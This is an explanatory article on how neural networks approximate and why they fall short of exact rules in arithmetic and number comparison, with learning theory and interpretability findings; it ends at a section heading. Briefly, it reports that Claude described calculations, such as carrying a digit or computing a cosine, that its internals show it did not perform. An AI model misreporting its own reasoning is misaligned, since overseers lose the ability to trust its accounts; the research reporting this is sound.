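# Statistical approximation and exact symbolic reasoning in AI systems

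## Two ways of getting an answer

A computer system can arrive at an answer by statistical approximation or by exact symbolic reasoning. A statistical system fits an adjustable mathematical function to many examples, then applies that function to new inputs. Its answers are more accurate when the new inputs closely resemble the examples. Face recognition systems and chatbots work mainly this way. A symbolic system, such as a pocket calculator, applies stated rules to symbols, so every step is either valid or an error.

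The symbolic approach was an early front-runner in AI. According to Scientific American, it relies on formal rules and explicit encodings of how concepts relate, and neural networks overtook it in the early 2010s. A neural network is a function made of many simple units with weighted links between them, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Nearly every prominent AI system today is built around a neural network, though many also use symbolic programs for part of the work. A test of a few hundred questions may not distinguish a network that is usually right from a procedure that is always right.

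### One sum, answered twice

The school method for adding 555 and 446 starts with the rightmost column, where 5 and 6 make 11, so you write 1 and carry 1. In the tens column, 5, 4 and the carried 1 make 10, so you write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column also makes 10, and the last carried 1 becomes the leading digit of the answer, 1001. These rules work for whole numbers of any length, even if whoever follows them has never seen the sum before.

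In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two five-digit numbers. They used 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums for training. The model reached about 99% accuracy on sums that were mostly absent from its training data, so it had not simply memorized a table. But it answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001.

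The wrong answer comes from how the network handles carries. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that, in outline, the network computes two things for each column: the last digit of that column's own sum, and whether the column to its right produces a carry by itself. This is enough for 45 + 46. For 555 + 446, it gives 1 in the units and, with the carry, 0 in the tens. But the tens digits, 5 and 4, add up to only 9 and produce no carry by themselves, so the hundreds digit stays at 9 when it should be 0. The network also writes its answer from left to right, so it must produce the leading digit first, even though that digit depends here on the units column.

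Carries that travel through several columns are rare in random sums, so a network can do very well in training without handling them. Such a network has learned a statistical shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer on the examples but is not the rule for addition.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit precisely. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit must be 5, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, so combining an approximate part with a precise one can give an exact answer. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human writing, but had to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide.

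### Predicting the next token

Developers train a language model to predict text, including any sums in that text, rather than programming it to add. They cut the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols, and train the network to predict each token from those before it. At every position, the network gives a probability to each possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for one half and about 4.6 for 1 in 100. The program adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens for a modern model, according to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025). Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions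 and to reason in writing.

The training distribution is the mix of inputs from which the training examples come. For the small adding network it was sums of five-digit numbers, and for a chatbot it is some blend of web pages, books and computer code. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that the statistical approach guarantees good results only on average, and only for inputs whose distribution is close to that of the training data. A sum that carries through four columns can look ordinary to a person and still be rare in the training data.

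A chain of thought changes a language model's task by having it write out intermediate steps before its answer. A course notebook from the University of Illinois (2026) shows the difference with a tiny model and the sum 82 + 78. In one version, the model must produce 160 straight away. In the other, it first writes that 2 + 8 = 10 with 1 to carry, then that 8 + 7 + 1 = 16 with 1 to carry, and only then 160. Each step requires adding only two or three small numbers, and the written carry becomes part of the text from which the model predicts what follows. The model can also begin with the units, as in the school method, instead of having to produce the leading digit first. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes this as iterative computation spread across tokens.

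*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that a suitable prompt could get a large model to write out intermediate reasoning steps without retraining. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems, from 16% to 47%, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Developers have since trained models to write out such steps.

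Written steps are still predictions, and any of them can be wrong. They can also misdescribe how the model reached its answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but their tools found no trace of that calculation inside the network.

### Accurate, exact, known to be correct

Average accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs drawn from some distribution, so it depends on both the network and the distribution. The 99% adding network would score far lower on a test made up only of long carries, even with the same weights. Correctness on every input doesn't depend on a distribution, and a single counterexample is enough to disprove it. György and colleagues use the established term "exact learning" for learning a rule to that standard.

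A perfect score on random tests does not establish that a system is exact. In a contest that the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs, entrants in 2026 competed to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random pairs. One trained entry with 95 adjustable weights scored 99.03%, so it is accurate but not exact. The smallest trained entry has 62 weights and scored 100%. It may well be exact, but there are 10²⁰ possible pairs. By a standard statistical rule, 10,000 random tests without an error are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or some 30 quadrillion wrong sums. The contest adds ten hand-picked hard cases, including the longest carries, which help more than another ten random ones would.

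Other entrants skipped training and set the weights by hand, getting down to 10. Here the designer can reason from the weights to the conclusion that the network adds correctly, and the contest accepts such entries as constructive proof that a transformer can represent addition. That is a real result: exactness is not beyond networks as such. The difficulty lies in getting there by training, and in knowing that one has arrived. (Even hand-set weights need some care, since at least two of the entries specify high-precision 64-bit arithmetic.)

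A network could add every pair of numbers correctly without anyone having the evidence to know it. After finding the carry failure, Quirke, Neo and Barez trained 46 new networks to add, subtract or do both, generally with two or three layers, on data with extra cascades of carries and borrows. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million test questions. A network just under that limit could still get nearly 100,000 of the 10 billion five-digit sums wrong, so they examined how the networks worked inside. Of the 29 accurate networks, 27 could add, and all 27 had the same working parts, including one that sorts columns into those that carry, those that do not, and those that add up to 9 and so depend on the neighboring column. The algorithm they reconstructed from these parts is provably correct. It matches the networks closely but not completely. In one five-digit network, keeping only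 the parts they had identified preserved 94% of its accuracy. This is much better evidence than a test score, but it does not prove that the network itself is correct.

The gap between accurate and exact is easy to see with continuous quantities. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a network of twelve units to trace a circle. It drew a polygon with twelve corners, off by up to 0.08 on a radius of 1. More units would add corners and reduce the error, but the result would never be a circle. Exact answers are easier to get with digits, because a rough internal quantity can still round to exactly the right symbol.

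People can also know that something is correct without understanding it. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the prime numbers. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two organizations behind the proof checker Lean and its library had confirmed the proof while mathematicians were still struggling to read it.

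### When close is good enough

Approximation is the right tool for many tasks because they have no exact rule to apply. No one can write down which arrangements of pixels make up a particular person's face, or which wordings turn a polite email into a cold one. György and colleagues put image and speech recognition in this class, where the data alone define the correct answer. A model that judges tone well 95% of the time may be about as good as a careful human reader, and where readers disagree, it is unclear what getting the other 5% right would mean.

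Approximation also copes with messy inputs. A person who hears that all buildings have windows concludes at once that a given house has windows. György and colleagues note that a formal system cannot draw this conclusion until someone specifies that a house is a building. Ordinary conversation takes a great many such facts for granted, which is why symbolic systems were so brittle outside narrow fields.

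Other tasks require an exact answer. If one digit of the account number in a bank transfer is wrong, the money goes to the wrong place unless a check digit reveals the error. If one bit of a 256-bit cryptographic key is wrong, the file decrypts to noise. A proof with one invalid step in a thousand does not prove its theorem. The rules for these tasks are known, and an answer that is nearly right is no more useful than a wild guess, and may be less useful because the error is harder to spot.

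Symbolic programs can still be wrong. György and colleagues themselves say that rule-based systems are free of error provided that their programs are. A program that stores whole numbers in 32 bits can add 1 to 2,147,483,647 and get a large negative number. A calendar that treats every fourth year as a leap year will be wrong in 2100, even if it applies its rule correctly. Most decimal fractions have no exact binary form, so in standard floating-point arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. But a fault in a symbolic program is in a particular line or rule, and fixing it corrects every input that the fault affected. Training a network on the cases that earlier networks failed doesn't guarantee this. After such training, 17 of the 46 arithmetic networks still missed the accuracy bar, including most of those that learned only subtraction.

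### The dispute since 1988

Cognitive scientists have long disagreed about whether neural networks can follow rules at all. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that understanding a language is systematic, meaning that the ability to understand one sentence comes with the ability to understand related ones. Every English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas someone who had only memorized a phrase book might know just one of them. A symbolic system builds both sentences from the same parts by the same rule, so if it can build one, it can build the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a network doesn't guarantee this. They accepted that a network might implement a rule system, but argued that the rules would then explain the systematicity.

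In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), Chater and Oaksford replied that researchers were already building networks with structured representations. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a mathematical way for a network to bind a word to its role in a sentence. But in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that a network that represents each item by its own fitted numbers cannot extend a universal rule to items it was not trained on.

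Modern models have changed the debate but not settled it. Griffiths and colleagues hold that scale, better training and written-out reasoning have made the gap between networks and people smaller than ever, and that people are less systematic than the 1988 argument supposed. Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026). They re-examined a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented in 2023 as meeting the challenge, and found that it struggled with rules only slightly different from those in its training. They also insist that the original question was whether network theories explain why minds always behave systematically, not whether a network can do so. People who only need correct answers from an AI system don't have to resolve that question. György and colleagues largely set it aside and treat systematic behavior as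 a requirement for AI systems, whatever the truth about minds.

Tools have made the two approaches harder to separate. A language model that passes its arithmetic to a calculator gets the digits right, which optimists take as a sign that the gap is closing and Marcus takes as a concession that networks need symbolic help. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), he pointed to leaked source code of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, which has a 3,167-line program at its center, much of it conventional if-then branching. After the Riemann proof, he stressed in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) how heavily the work had relied on Lean and its library of formal mathematics, and doubted that fields such as medicine or business could supply anything similar. He seems right that the symbolic part was essential, though no symbolic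 program had found the proof without a network.

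## Comparing two numbers: why examples do not settle a rule

Long carries are rare in random sums, so the small adding network could miss them and still score 99%. György and colleagues study an even simpler task, in which one can make the rare case as rare as one likes. A learner, meaning any procedure that takes labeled examples and returns a rule, sees random pairs of whole numbers, each labeled yes or no. The learner must work out whether yes means the first number is greater than the second, or greater than or equal to it.

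The two rules disagree only on ties, so a learner that settles on the wrong one gets every tie wrong and every other pair right. Among the 16 possible pairs of 2-bit numbers (0 to 3), 4 are ties, so a random pair is a tie one time in four. With m bits, the probability is 2⁻ᵐ. For m = 32, a common size for whole numbers in a computer, that is about one pair in 4.3 billion.

The task is otherwise easy. Every possible pair is equally likely to come up, and either rule gives yes for about half of them, so the learner sees plenty of both labels. Both rules are linear, which makes them about as simple as rules on bits can be. Each bit of the first number has a weight equal to its place value (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), each bit of the second number has the same weight with a minus sign, and the total is the sum of the weights of the bits that are 1. "Greater than or equal to" gives yes if the total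 is at least 0, and "greater than" gives yes if it is at least 1.

### Average loss and worst loss

Ordinary training aims at a low average. Write ℓ(f, x) for the loss of rule f on input x, which here is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and ρ(x) for the probability of x. The average loss is

A(f, ρ) = Σ ρ(x) · ℓ(f, x), summed over all inputs x.

Exact learning has a different objective, the loss on the worst input:

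W(f) = max ℓ(f, x), taken over all inputs x.

For the wrong comparison rule on random 32-bit numbers, A is about 0.00000000023 and W is 1.

W(f) is also the highest average loss that f can have under any distribution. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so A never exceeds W, and A equals W when the distribution puts all its weight on the worst input. From this, György and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants a general-purpose system to work for all its users is already asking for exactness, because the developer does not know what mix of questions they will bring. A fixed set of benchmarks covers only a few distributions.

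The standard dates from the 1980s. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) required a learner to stop and give a single, exactly correct answer. She compared this with Leslie Valiant's 1984 criterion, under which a learner only has to be "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with high probability, its rule disagrees with the true one on at most a small share of inputs. Most of the theory behind today's machine learning descends from Valiant's criterion.

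### How many examples it takes

The main theorem in György and colleagues applies to any set of candidate rules and any distribution of inputs. Suppose the two candidates that are hardest to tell apart disagree on a random input with probability p. Then every learner given fewer than 1/(2p) examples fails on at least one of the candidate rules with probability at least 1/4.

The proof uses the probability that n random examples all miss the region where the two rules disagree. This probability is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − np. When all the examples miss the region, both rules give them the same labels, so the learner returns the same answer under either rule, and that answer must be wrong for at least one of them. The learner's probabilities of failure under the two rules therefore add up to at least 1 − np. If n is below 1/(2p), this sum is more than 1/2, so at least one of the two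 probabilities is more than 1/4.

For 32-bit numbers, 1/(2p) is 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion examples. For 64-bit numbers it is about 9 × 10¹⁸, and a computer reading a billion pairs a second would need nearly 300 years to read that many. The task is still possible under the theorem, because one labeled tie is enough to settle the rule. A sample of about 13 billion random 32-bit pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one tie.

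Learning a rule with low average error takes far less data than learning the exact rule. For linear rules on d bits, the error of a rule that fits n random examples shrinks roughly in proportion to d·log(n)/n, regardless of the distribution or the number of possible inputs. There are at most 2^(d²) different linear rules on d bits. For a pair of 32-bit numbers, d is 64, so by a standard counting argument, about 285,000 random pairs are enough to give 99% confidence that any linear rule that fits them all is at least 99% accurate. Getting from 99% accuracy to the exact rule takes thousands of times more data, nearly all of it uninformative.

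Every pair here has the same chance of appearing in the training data, so in principle the data do not have the gaps in coverage that people often blame for this kind of failure. György and colleagues give an even starker case, in which one rule always returns no and another returns yes only when all d bits are 0. With 100 bits, the two rules differ on one input in about 10³⁰.

### Why ordinary networks pay the full price

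The theorem shows only that each learner fails on some candidate rule, while a developer needs only one learner to succeed at one task. For example, a program that always returned "greater than or equal to", without using the data, would be correct whenever that was the rule. A second theorem, about learners with symmetries, rules out some of these cases.

A learner has label symmetry if swapping yes and no throughout its training data only swaps yes and no in its predictions. It has variable symmetry if reordering the input bits only reorders them in the same way in the rule it learns. Exchanging the two numbers turns the rule "first number greater than or equal to second" into "second greater than or equal to first", and then swapping yes and no turns that into "first greater than second". A learner with both symmetries is therefore as likely to fail on "greater than or equal to" as on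 "greater than". With fewer than 2³¹ random pairs, it fails on "greater than or equal to" with probability at least 1/4.

Multilayer perceptrons, the basic kind of network in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, have both symmetries when training starts from suitable random weights. Transformers do not treat positions as interchangeable, but an untrained one does treat the symbols 0 and 1 as interchangeable. Exchanging all the 0s and 1s also reverses which number is larger, so the same argument applies. It does not apply to a language model already trained on much of the web, because that training has broken these symmetries. Such a model may well favor one of the two rules, but possibly the wrong one.

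A preference for simple rules, which people often credit for the success of neural networks, doesn't decide between the two rules either. It can explain why a learner prefers addition to a variant that changes above a certain size, but "greater than" and "greater than or equal to" are equally simple.

Training can also be slow even when the data are good. For a linear rule, gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting the weights, approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. György and colleagues simulated this on a small, well-chosen set of examples for which the maximum-margin classifier is exactly the right rule. Training reached the rule, but so slowly that they had to plot the time on an exponential scale. One likely reason is that the correct rule needs very unequal weights, because the highest bit of a 32-bit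 number counts 2³¹ times as much as the lowest. Another is that the penalty on an example almost vanishes once the model gets it clearly right, so late corrections are tiny.

Even when the examples were drawn at random from only the hardest pairs, those nearest the boundary, the number that the maximum-margin classifier needed grew exponentially with m.

### Choosing the examples

Someone who knows the rule can teach it with much less data. Suppose the rule is a minimum age of 18, in whole years. The examples "17, no" and "18, yes" rule out every other cutoff. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) extends this to a cutoff anywhere on a line, where two examples, one just below the cutoff and one just above it, are enough however precisely the learner has to locate it. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) explains that random examples are much less efficient. A learner needs on the order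 of a million of them to get the error down to one in a million. If it can choose its own questions, it needs only about 20 answers, because each answer can halve the interval in which the cutoff must lie.

György and colleagues prove that a maximum-margin classifier on d bits can learn any linear rule exactly from at most 2d + 2 examples chosen for that rule. For a pair of 32-bit numbers, that is at most 130 examples, compared with more than 2 billion random ones. The proof uses the fact that a few of the points nearest the boundary are enough to determine it.

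But the teaching set has to suit the learner. They expect that a multilayer perceptron given the same 130 examples would do very poorly, because it could fit so few examples in too many ways. A more powerful learner generally needs a larger teaching set, and finding the smallest one may not be feasible. The teacher must also already know the rule.

Angluin instead let the learner ask questions, using the comparison of poker hands as an example. In a membership query, the learner names two hands and asks whether the first beats the second. In an equivalence query, it proposes a whole rule, such as "the first hand has two or three cards of equal value", and the teacher either confirms the rule or returns a counterexample. With numbers, one membership query about 7 and 7 is enough to tell the two rules apart. One equivalence query would also be enough, because the only possible counterexample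 is a tie.

If the learner always proposes the majority view of the rules still in play, each counterexample eliminates at least half of them. For linear rules on 64 bits, this would take at most 4,096 counterexamples, though keeping track of so many rules would be far too slow in practice. But if the target is one unknown string of n bits, and the learner may only guess strings, it can need 2ⁿ − 1 equivalence queries to identify the string exactly, while approximate learning needs a number of random examples that grows only in proportion to n. Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, later proved that equivalence queries alone cannot efficiently identify finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states.

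An equivalence query is also hard to answer, because the teacher has to find an error if there is one anywhere. Angluin therefore considered an easier substitute, which is to draw random examples and accept the proposed rule if it agrees with all of them. People test AI systems on random benchmark questions in essentially the same way. She showed that this substitution makes an exact learning method only probably approximately correct.

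### Building in the structure

Exact learning from few examples is also possible when the form of the learner already matches the rule. To compare two numbers of equal length, a person reads the digits from the left until a pair differs, and that difference decides the answer. The person only has to remember which of three states applies: equal so far, first number ahead, or second number ahead. A learner limited to this procedure can learn how to handle ties from one-bit numbers, where half of all pairs are ties. What it learns also applies to 32-bit numbers, because a tie ends in the same "equal so far" state at every length.

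He and Wu (2026) turn this idea into a theorem in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*. They start from a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke about "quus", an imagined operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has no evidence against quus. He and Wu show that a learner whose decisions depend on a position or a count always faces this problem, because longer inputs contain positions or counts it has never encountered. If a learner's decisions depend only on the current symbol, a limited memory state, a limited set of stored records and whether things are the same or different, then finite experience determines its rule for every input that its memory can hold. After they trained such a system on strings of at most five symbols and enlarged its memory, it reversed a string of a million symbols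 without error.

Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) proved a related result for binary addition in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*. Each of their training examples gives one local instruction, such as what to do with two bits that are both 1. The trained network applies these instructions repeatedly, and rounding its output to 0 or 1 after each step keeps small errors from building up. Forty examples cover addition for all pairs of 10-bit numbers, of which there are just over a million. But the proof assumes infinitely wide networks and averages the output of many of them. The inputs also need a special encoding, longer numbers require retraining, and someone has to write the instructions, which is close to writing a program.

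Graphs (networks of points and links) suit this approach better because every point can follow the same local instructions. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to standard procedures for searching a graph and finding shortest routes. As long as no point has too many links, the number of instructions stays constant or grows only with the logarithm of the maximum graph size.

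According to Rocha and colleagues, exactness in every known repair comes from structure that a person put there in advance. They conclude that this limits what larger models alone can achieve. Some evidence points the other way. In an experiment from *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer trained on problems that needed at most 4 steps solved every test problem of up to 11 steps. Nobody wrote the procedure into the network, although a person still chose the training mix, and the paper argues that success depends on that choice.

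Worked steps alone would not solve the comparison problem. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) likens learning from them to watching a master mathematician at work instead of seeing only the finished proofs, but the steps for "greater than" and "greater than or equal to" can be identical on every pair except a tie. If the training pairs are random 32-bit numbers, the theorem still applies. Besides worked steps, the learner needs some short numbers or a few deliberate ties.

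### Ties in practice, and rules in words

Ties are more common in real inputs than among random 32-bit numbers, because people apply for things on the day they become old enough and shoppers add an item to reach the minimum for free delivery. A rule that is wrong on ties would soon cause complaints. Common ties also make the rule easier to learn. If 1% of training examples are ties, the theorem guarantees trouble only below 50 examples. The figure of 2 billion therefore has little relevance to age checks or prices.

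The theorem still applies in such cases, but the rare disagreement occurs elsewhere. Someone born on February 29 never turns 18 in a leap year, so an age rule has to specify February 28 or March 1. Two systems that differ only on this point disagree about roughly one person in 1,461, and only on a single day of that person's life. A developer who knows about leap days can add an example. Exceptions that nobody has thought of are harder to handle, because nobody can choose examples for them.

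The theorem does not apply to a model that receives the rule in words, because the proof depends on the learner having the same evidence under both rules. The phrase "at least 18" specifies a rule that billions of random pairs might not settle. Today's language models usually receive rules in words, so the theorem describes training from labeled examples much better than it describes everyday use. Long multiplication shows, though, that knowing a rule is different from carrying it out correctly every time.

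The model must also have learned what the words mean. Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Limits for learning with Language Models* that no finite training could teach a language model the full meaning of "every". They gave the example of a robot told to tighten every screw on a door, where tightening most of them is not enough. Their proof assumes either that the model's confidence always fades as texts get longer, or that the model begins with no preference among hypotheses, including those that agree on short lists and differ on long ones. The second assumption would make learning the word impossible for any learner, including a human. The concern about the robot is reasonable, but the impossibility proof seems to depend more on its assumptions than on anything specific to language models.

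### Is correctness on every input too much to ask?

A rule that fails only on ties is clearly good enough for some uses. A system that compared a million random pairs of 32-bit numbers a day would encounter a tie about once every 12 years, and few people would spend much to prevent that mistake. Worst loss is also a poor measure of progress, since it is 1 whether a rule fails on one input or on all of them.

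Requiring correctness on every input is more reasonable where mistakes are serious or where someone may look for them, because an attacker can submit a tie every time. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) predicts that transformers in general will be exact on many inputs but have rare, severe failures at decision boundaries, where a small change to the input flips the correct answer. Ties are right next to such a boundary. A developer can also specify which inputs are valid and require correctness only on those.

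György and colleagues raise several objections to their own position. The first is that existing methods are working, because developers keep finding failures and adding data, and may eventually arrive at a teaching set without planning to. They accept that this could happen but reply that even unlikely errors become unacceptable as AI systems become able to cause catastrophes. They add that naming the goal would speed up progress. The objection has become stronger since they wrote in June 2025, as the Riemann proof shows, although that work relied on a proof checker.

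Another objection is that nobody could verify success. Testing a network on every pair of 32-bit numbers would take 2⁶⁴ runs, or about 18 billion billion. Formal verification and the study of networks' inner workings are possible alternatives to testing every pair. A goal can be worth pursuing even when success is hard to confirm, but that does not help a user who needs a guarantee.

A critic might also propose leaving exact reasoning to symbolic programs and using learning only to guide their search, so that a bad guess slows the search but never produces a wrong answer. They agree that this works in games and formal mathematics, where problems are already stated in symbols. A problem in ordinary language must first be translated by a learned component, and an error in the translation invalidates everything that follows. They cite an early 2025 system whose translations of mathematical statements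 were correct 76% of the time on familiar kinds of problem and 46% on unfamiliar ones.

No published rebuttal seems to have appeared by December 2026. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues cite the paper with approval and are also concerned that small errors compound when a network repeats a step many times. The theorem is hard to dispute, but it isn't enough to justify the paper's call for researchers to "fundamentally shift" their approach. It rules out learning an exact rule from a modest number of random examples alone, and developers already give their models chosen examples, worked steps and rules stated in words.

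## Multiplication: when one wrong digit spoils the answer

Language models can recite the rules of long multiplication, which appear many times in their training text. Yet the best models of early 2023 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only about 60% of the time. When two numbers are added, each column contains two digits and a carry of at most 1, but a column in long multiplication can contain many more terms and a much larger carry, so a network has far more to keep track of.

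### One product, column by column

Multiplying 6,789 by 4,321 takes 16 small products, one for each pairing of a digit from the first number with a digit from the second. The school method adds these products in rows, but adding them in columns gives the same answer and makes it easier to see where each digit comes from. Units times units goes in the units column, tens times units in the tens column, tens times tens in the hundreds column, and so on. Each column's total is the sum of its products plus the carry from the column before. The last digit of that total goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry.

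| Column | Products | Sum | Carry in | Running total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 9×1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Tens | 9×2 + 8×1 | 26 | 0 | 26 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 9×3 + 8×2 + 7×1 | 50 | 2 | 52 | 2 |
| Thousands | 9×4 + 8×3 + 7×2 + 6×1 | 80 | 5 | 85 | 5 |
| Ten thousands | 8×4 + 7×3 + 6×2 | 65 | 8 | 73 | 3 |
| Hundred thousands | 7×4 + 6×3 | 46 | 7 | 53 | 3 |
| Millions | 6×4 | 24 | 5 | 29 | 9 |
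| Ten millions | none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Reading the last column from the bottom gives 29,335,269.

When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the units digit of the answer depends on two of the eight input digits, the tens digit on four and the hundreds digit on six. From the thousands up, every input digit can matter. For example, 4,321 × 6,789 is 29,335,269. Changing 4,321 to 4,322 gives 29,342,058, which differs in all of the last five digits. No product in the ten-thousands column involves the changed input digit, so that column changed only because of carries.

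The digits at the two ends are easier. The last digit depends only on 9 × 1, and a rough estimate, 6,800 × 4,300 = 29,240,000, gives the first two digits correctly. Neither method works for the middle digits, which depend on too many input digits to look up and require more precision than a rough estimate provides.

If a network gets each of the eight digits right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole product right 0.99⁸ of the time, or about 92%. At 90% per digit, it gets about 43% of products right. Errors that cluster in the same products make fewer products wrong. At 99% per digit, the share of correct products is between 92% and 99%, however the errors are distributed.

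Someone who needs only the rough size of a product may not notice the errors. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested several small models on nearly 17,000 products, from one digit by one digit up to three digits by four. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56% exactly right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. An error of that size in the product above would be about 320,000, which might be acceptable in a sales forecast but not in an invoice.

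### What models could do in 2023

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language models from early 2023 on multiplying numbers of up to five digits. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right and ChatGPT got 55%. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the smallest products and close to zero on the largest. Worked examples improved GPT-4's accuracy at most sizes, but it still fell toward zero as the numbers grew.

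They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million products, up to three digits by three and four by two. It became almost perfect on new products of those sizes but failed on larger ones. Training on written-out steps produced the same pattern, as did continuing to train long after accuracy had leveled off, which cost $50,000. They estimated that training on all products up to five digits by five would cost $12 million with answers alone and $700 million with the steps.

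To find out what the model had learned, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a computation graph, in which points stand for values and arrows lead from each value to the results that use it. For 7 × 49, 7 and 9 lead to 63, of which the 3 is written down and the 6 is carried. Then 7 and 4 lead to 28. Adding the carried 6 gives 34, and putting 34 in front of the 3 gives 343. A value and everything that led to it form a fragment of the graph.

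Researchers counted how often the fragments in each test calculation had appeared in the training data. Fragments from correctly answered products had appeared significantly more often than those from wrongly answered ones. The researchers concluded that the models were largely matching pieces of earlier calculations and had not learned the general procedure. The count alone doesn't prove this, because frequent fragments may also be easy ones, such as those with zeros.

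The written steps are stronger evidence. When a model trained on smaller products gave the correct answer to a four-digit by two-digit multiplication, its steps contained at least one error 82% of the time. Those answers can't have come from following the steps correctly. In the wrong calculations, wrong values came more often from correct operations on earlier mistakes than from new mistakes. This problem gets worse as procedures get longer.

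The models had also learned shortcuts for the first and last digits of the answer. The last digits of the two inputs determine the last digit of the product, and their first digits remove about 79% of the uncertainty about the product's first digit. The models often got these digits right even when the answer as a whole was wrong.

The paper suggested that transformers might be inherently limited on tasks like this. Models did fail on larger problems, but later models could multiply much longer numbers. The computer scientist Yuntian Deng told AIhub that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason in writing, struggled with numbers of more than nine digits, whereas the earlier GPT-4o had struggled with four.

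### Estimates, last digits and circles

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, using one pathway for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. The researchers replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute made of 30 million features, many of which respond to a property that a person can recognize. They traced which features influenced which, then tested the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

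In the rough pathway, a feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which then leads to a feature for a sum near 92. The precise pathway works like a lookup table with one entry for each pair of last digits. Its entry for 6 and 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The lookup entry for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no obvious sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the network uses the entry to calculate and has not simply memorized the citation. But Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried,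 and that their published examples are the successes.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, reports a less orderly method in other language models, mainly from the Llama family. These models use a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb that each raise the probability of certain answers. One unit, for example, makes results from 4 to 6 more likely. Each rule is unreliable alone, but together they often favor the correct answer. This is compatible with the finding about Claude, whose rough pathway and lookup table are also partial rules that work only in combination. Both findings come from short answers, since Nikankin and colleagues studied answers that fit in a single token and Claude's sum had only two digits.

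An estimate and a last digit are enough to determine a two-digit sum, but not a long product. If the product is 29,335,269, an estimate accurate to 1% leaves nearly 590,000 possible numbers, about 59,000 of which end in 9. A network can therefore get the approximate size and last digit of a long product right with almost no information about the middle digits.

Some networks compute last digits with a kind of clock arithmetic. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a language model that represents each number by its positions on several circles, including circles with 2, 5 and 10 positions. To add 6 and 8 on the circle of 5, the model combines their positions, 1 and 3, to reach 4, which is the position of 14. It does this on all the circles in parallel. Changing the positions on all the circles at once changed the model's answer, so the circles are part of how it calculates.

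Circles of this kind could explain a pattern in the errors that Bolton and colleagues found. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 93% of the time, compared with 44% for random wrong digits. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models they tested, so it probably doesn't hold for networks in general.

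### Why ordinary training misses the middle digits
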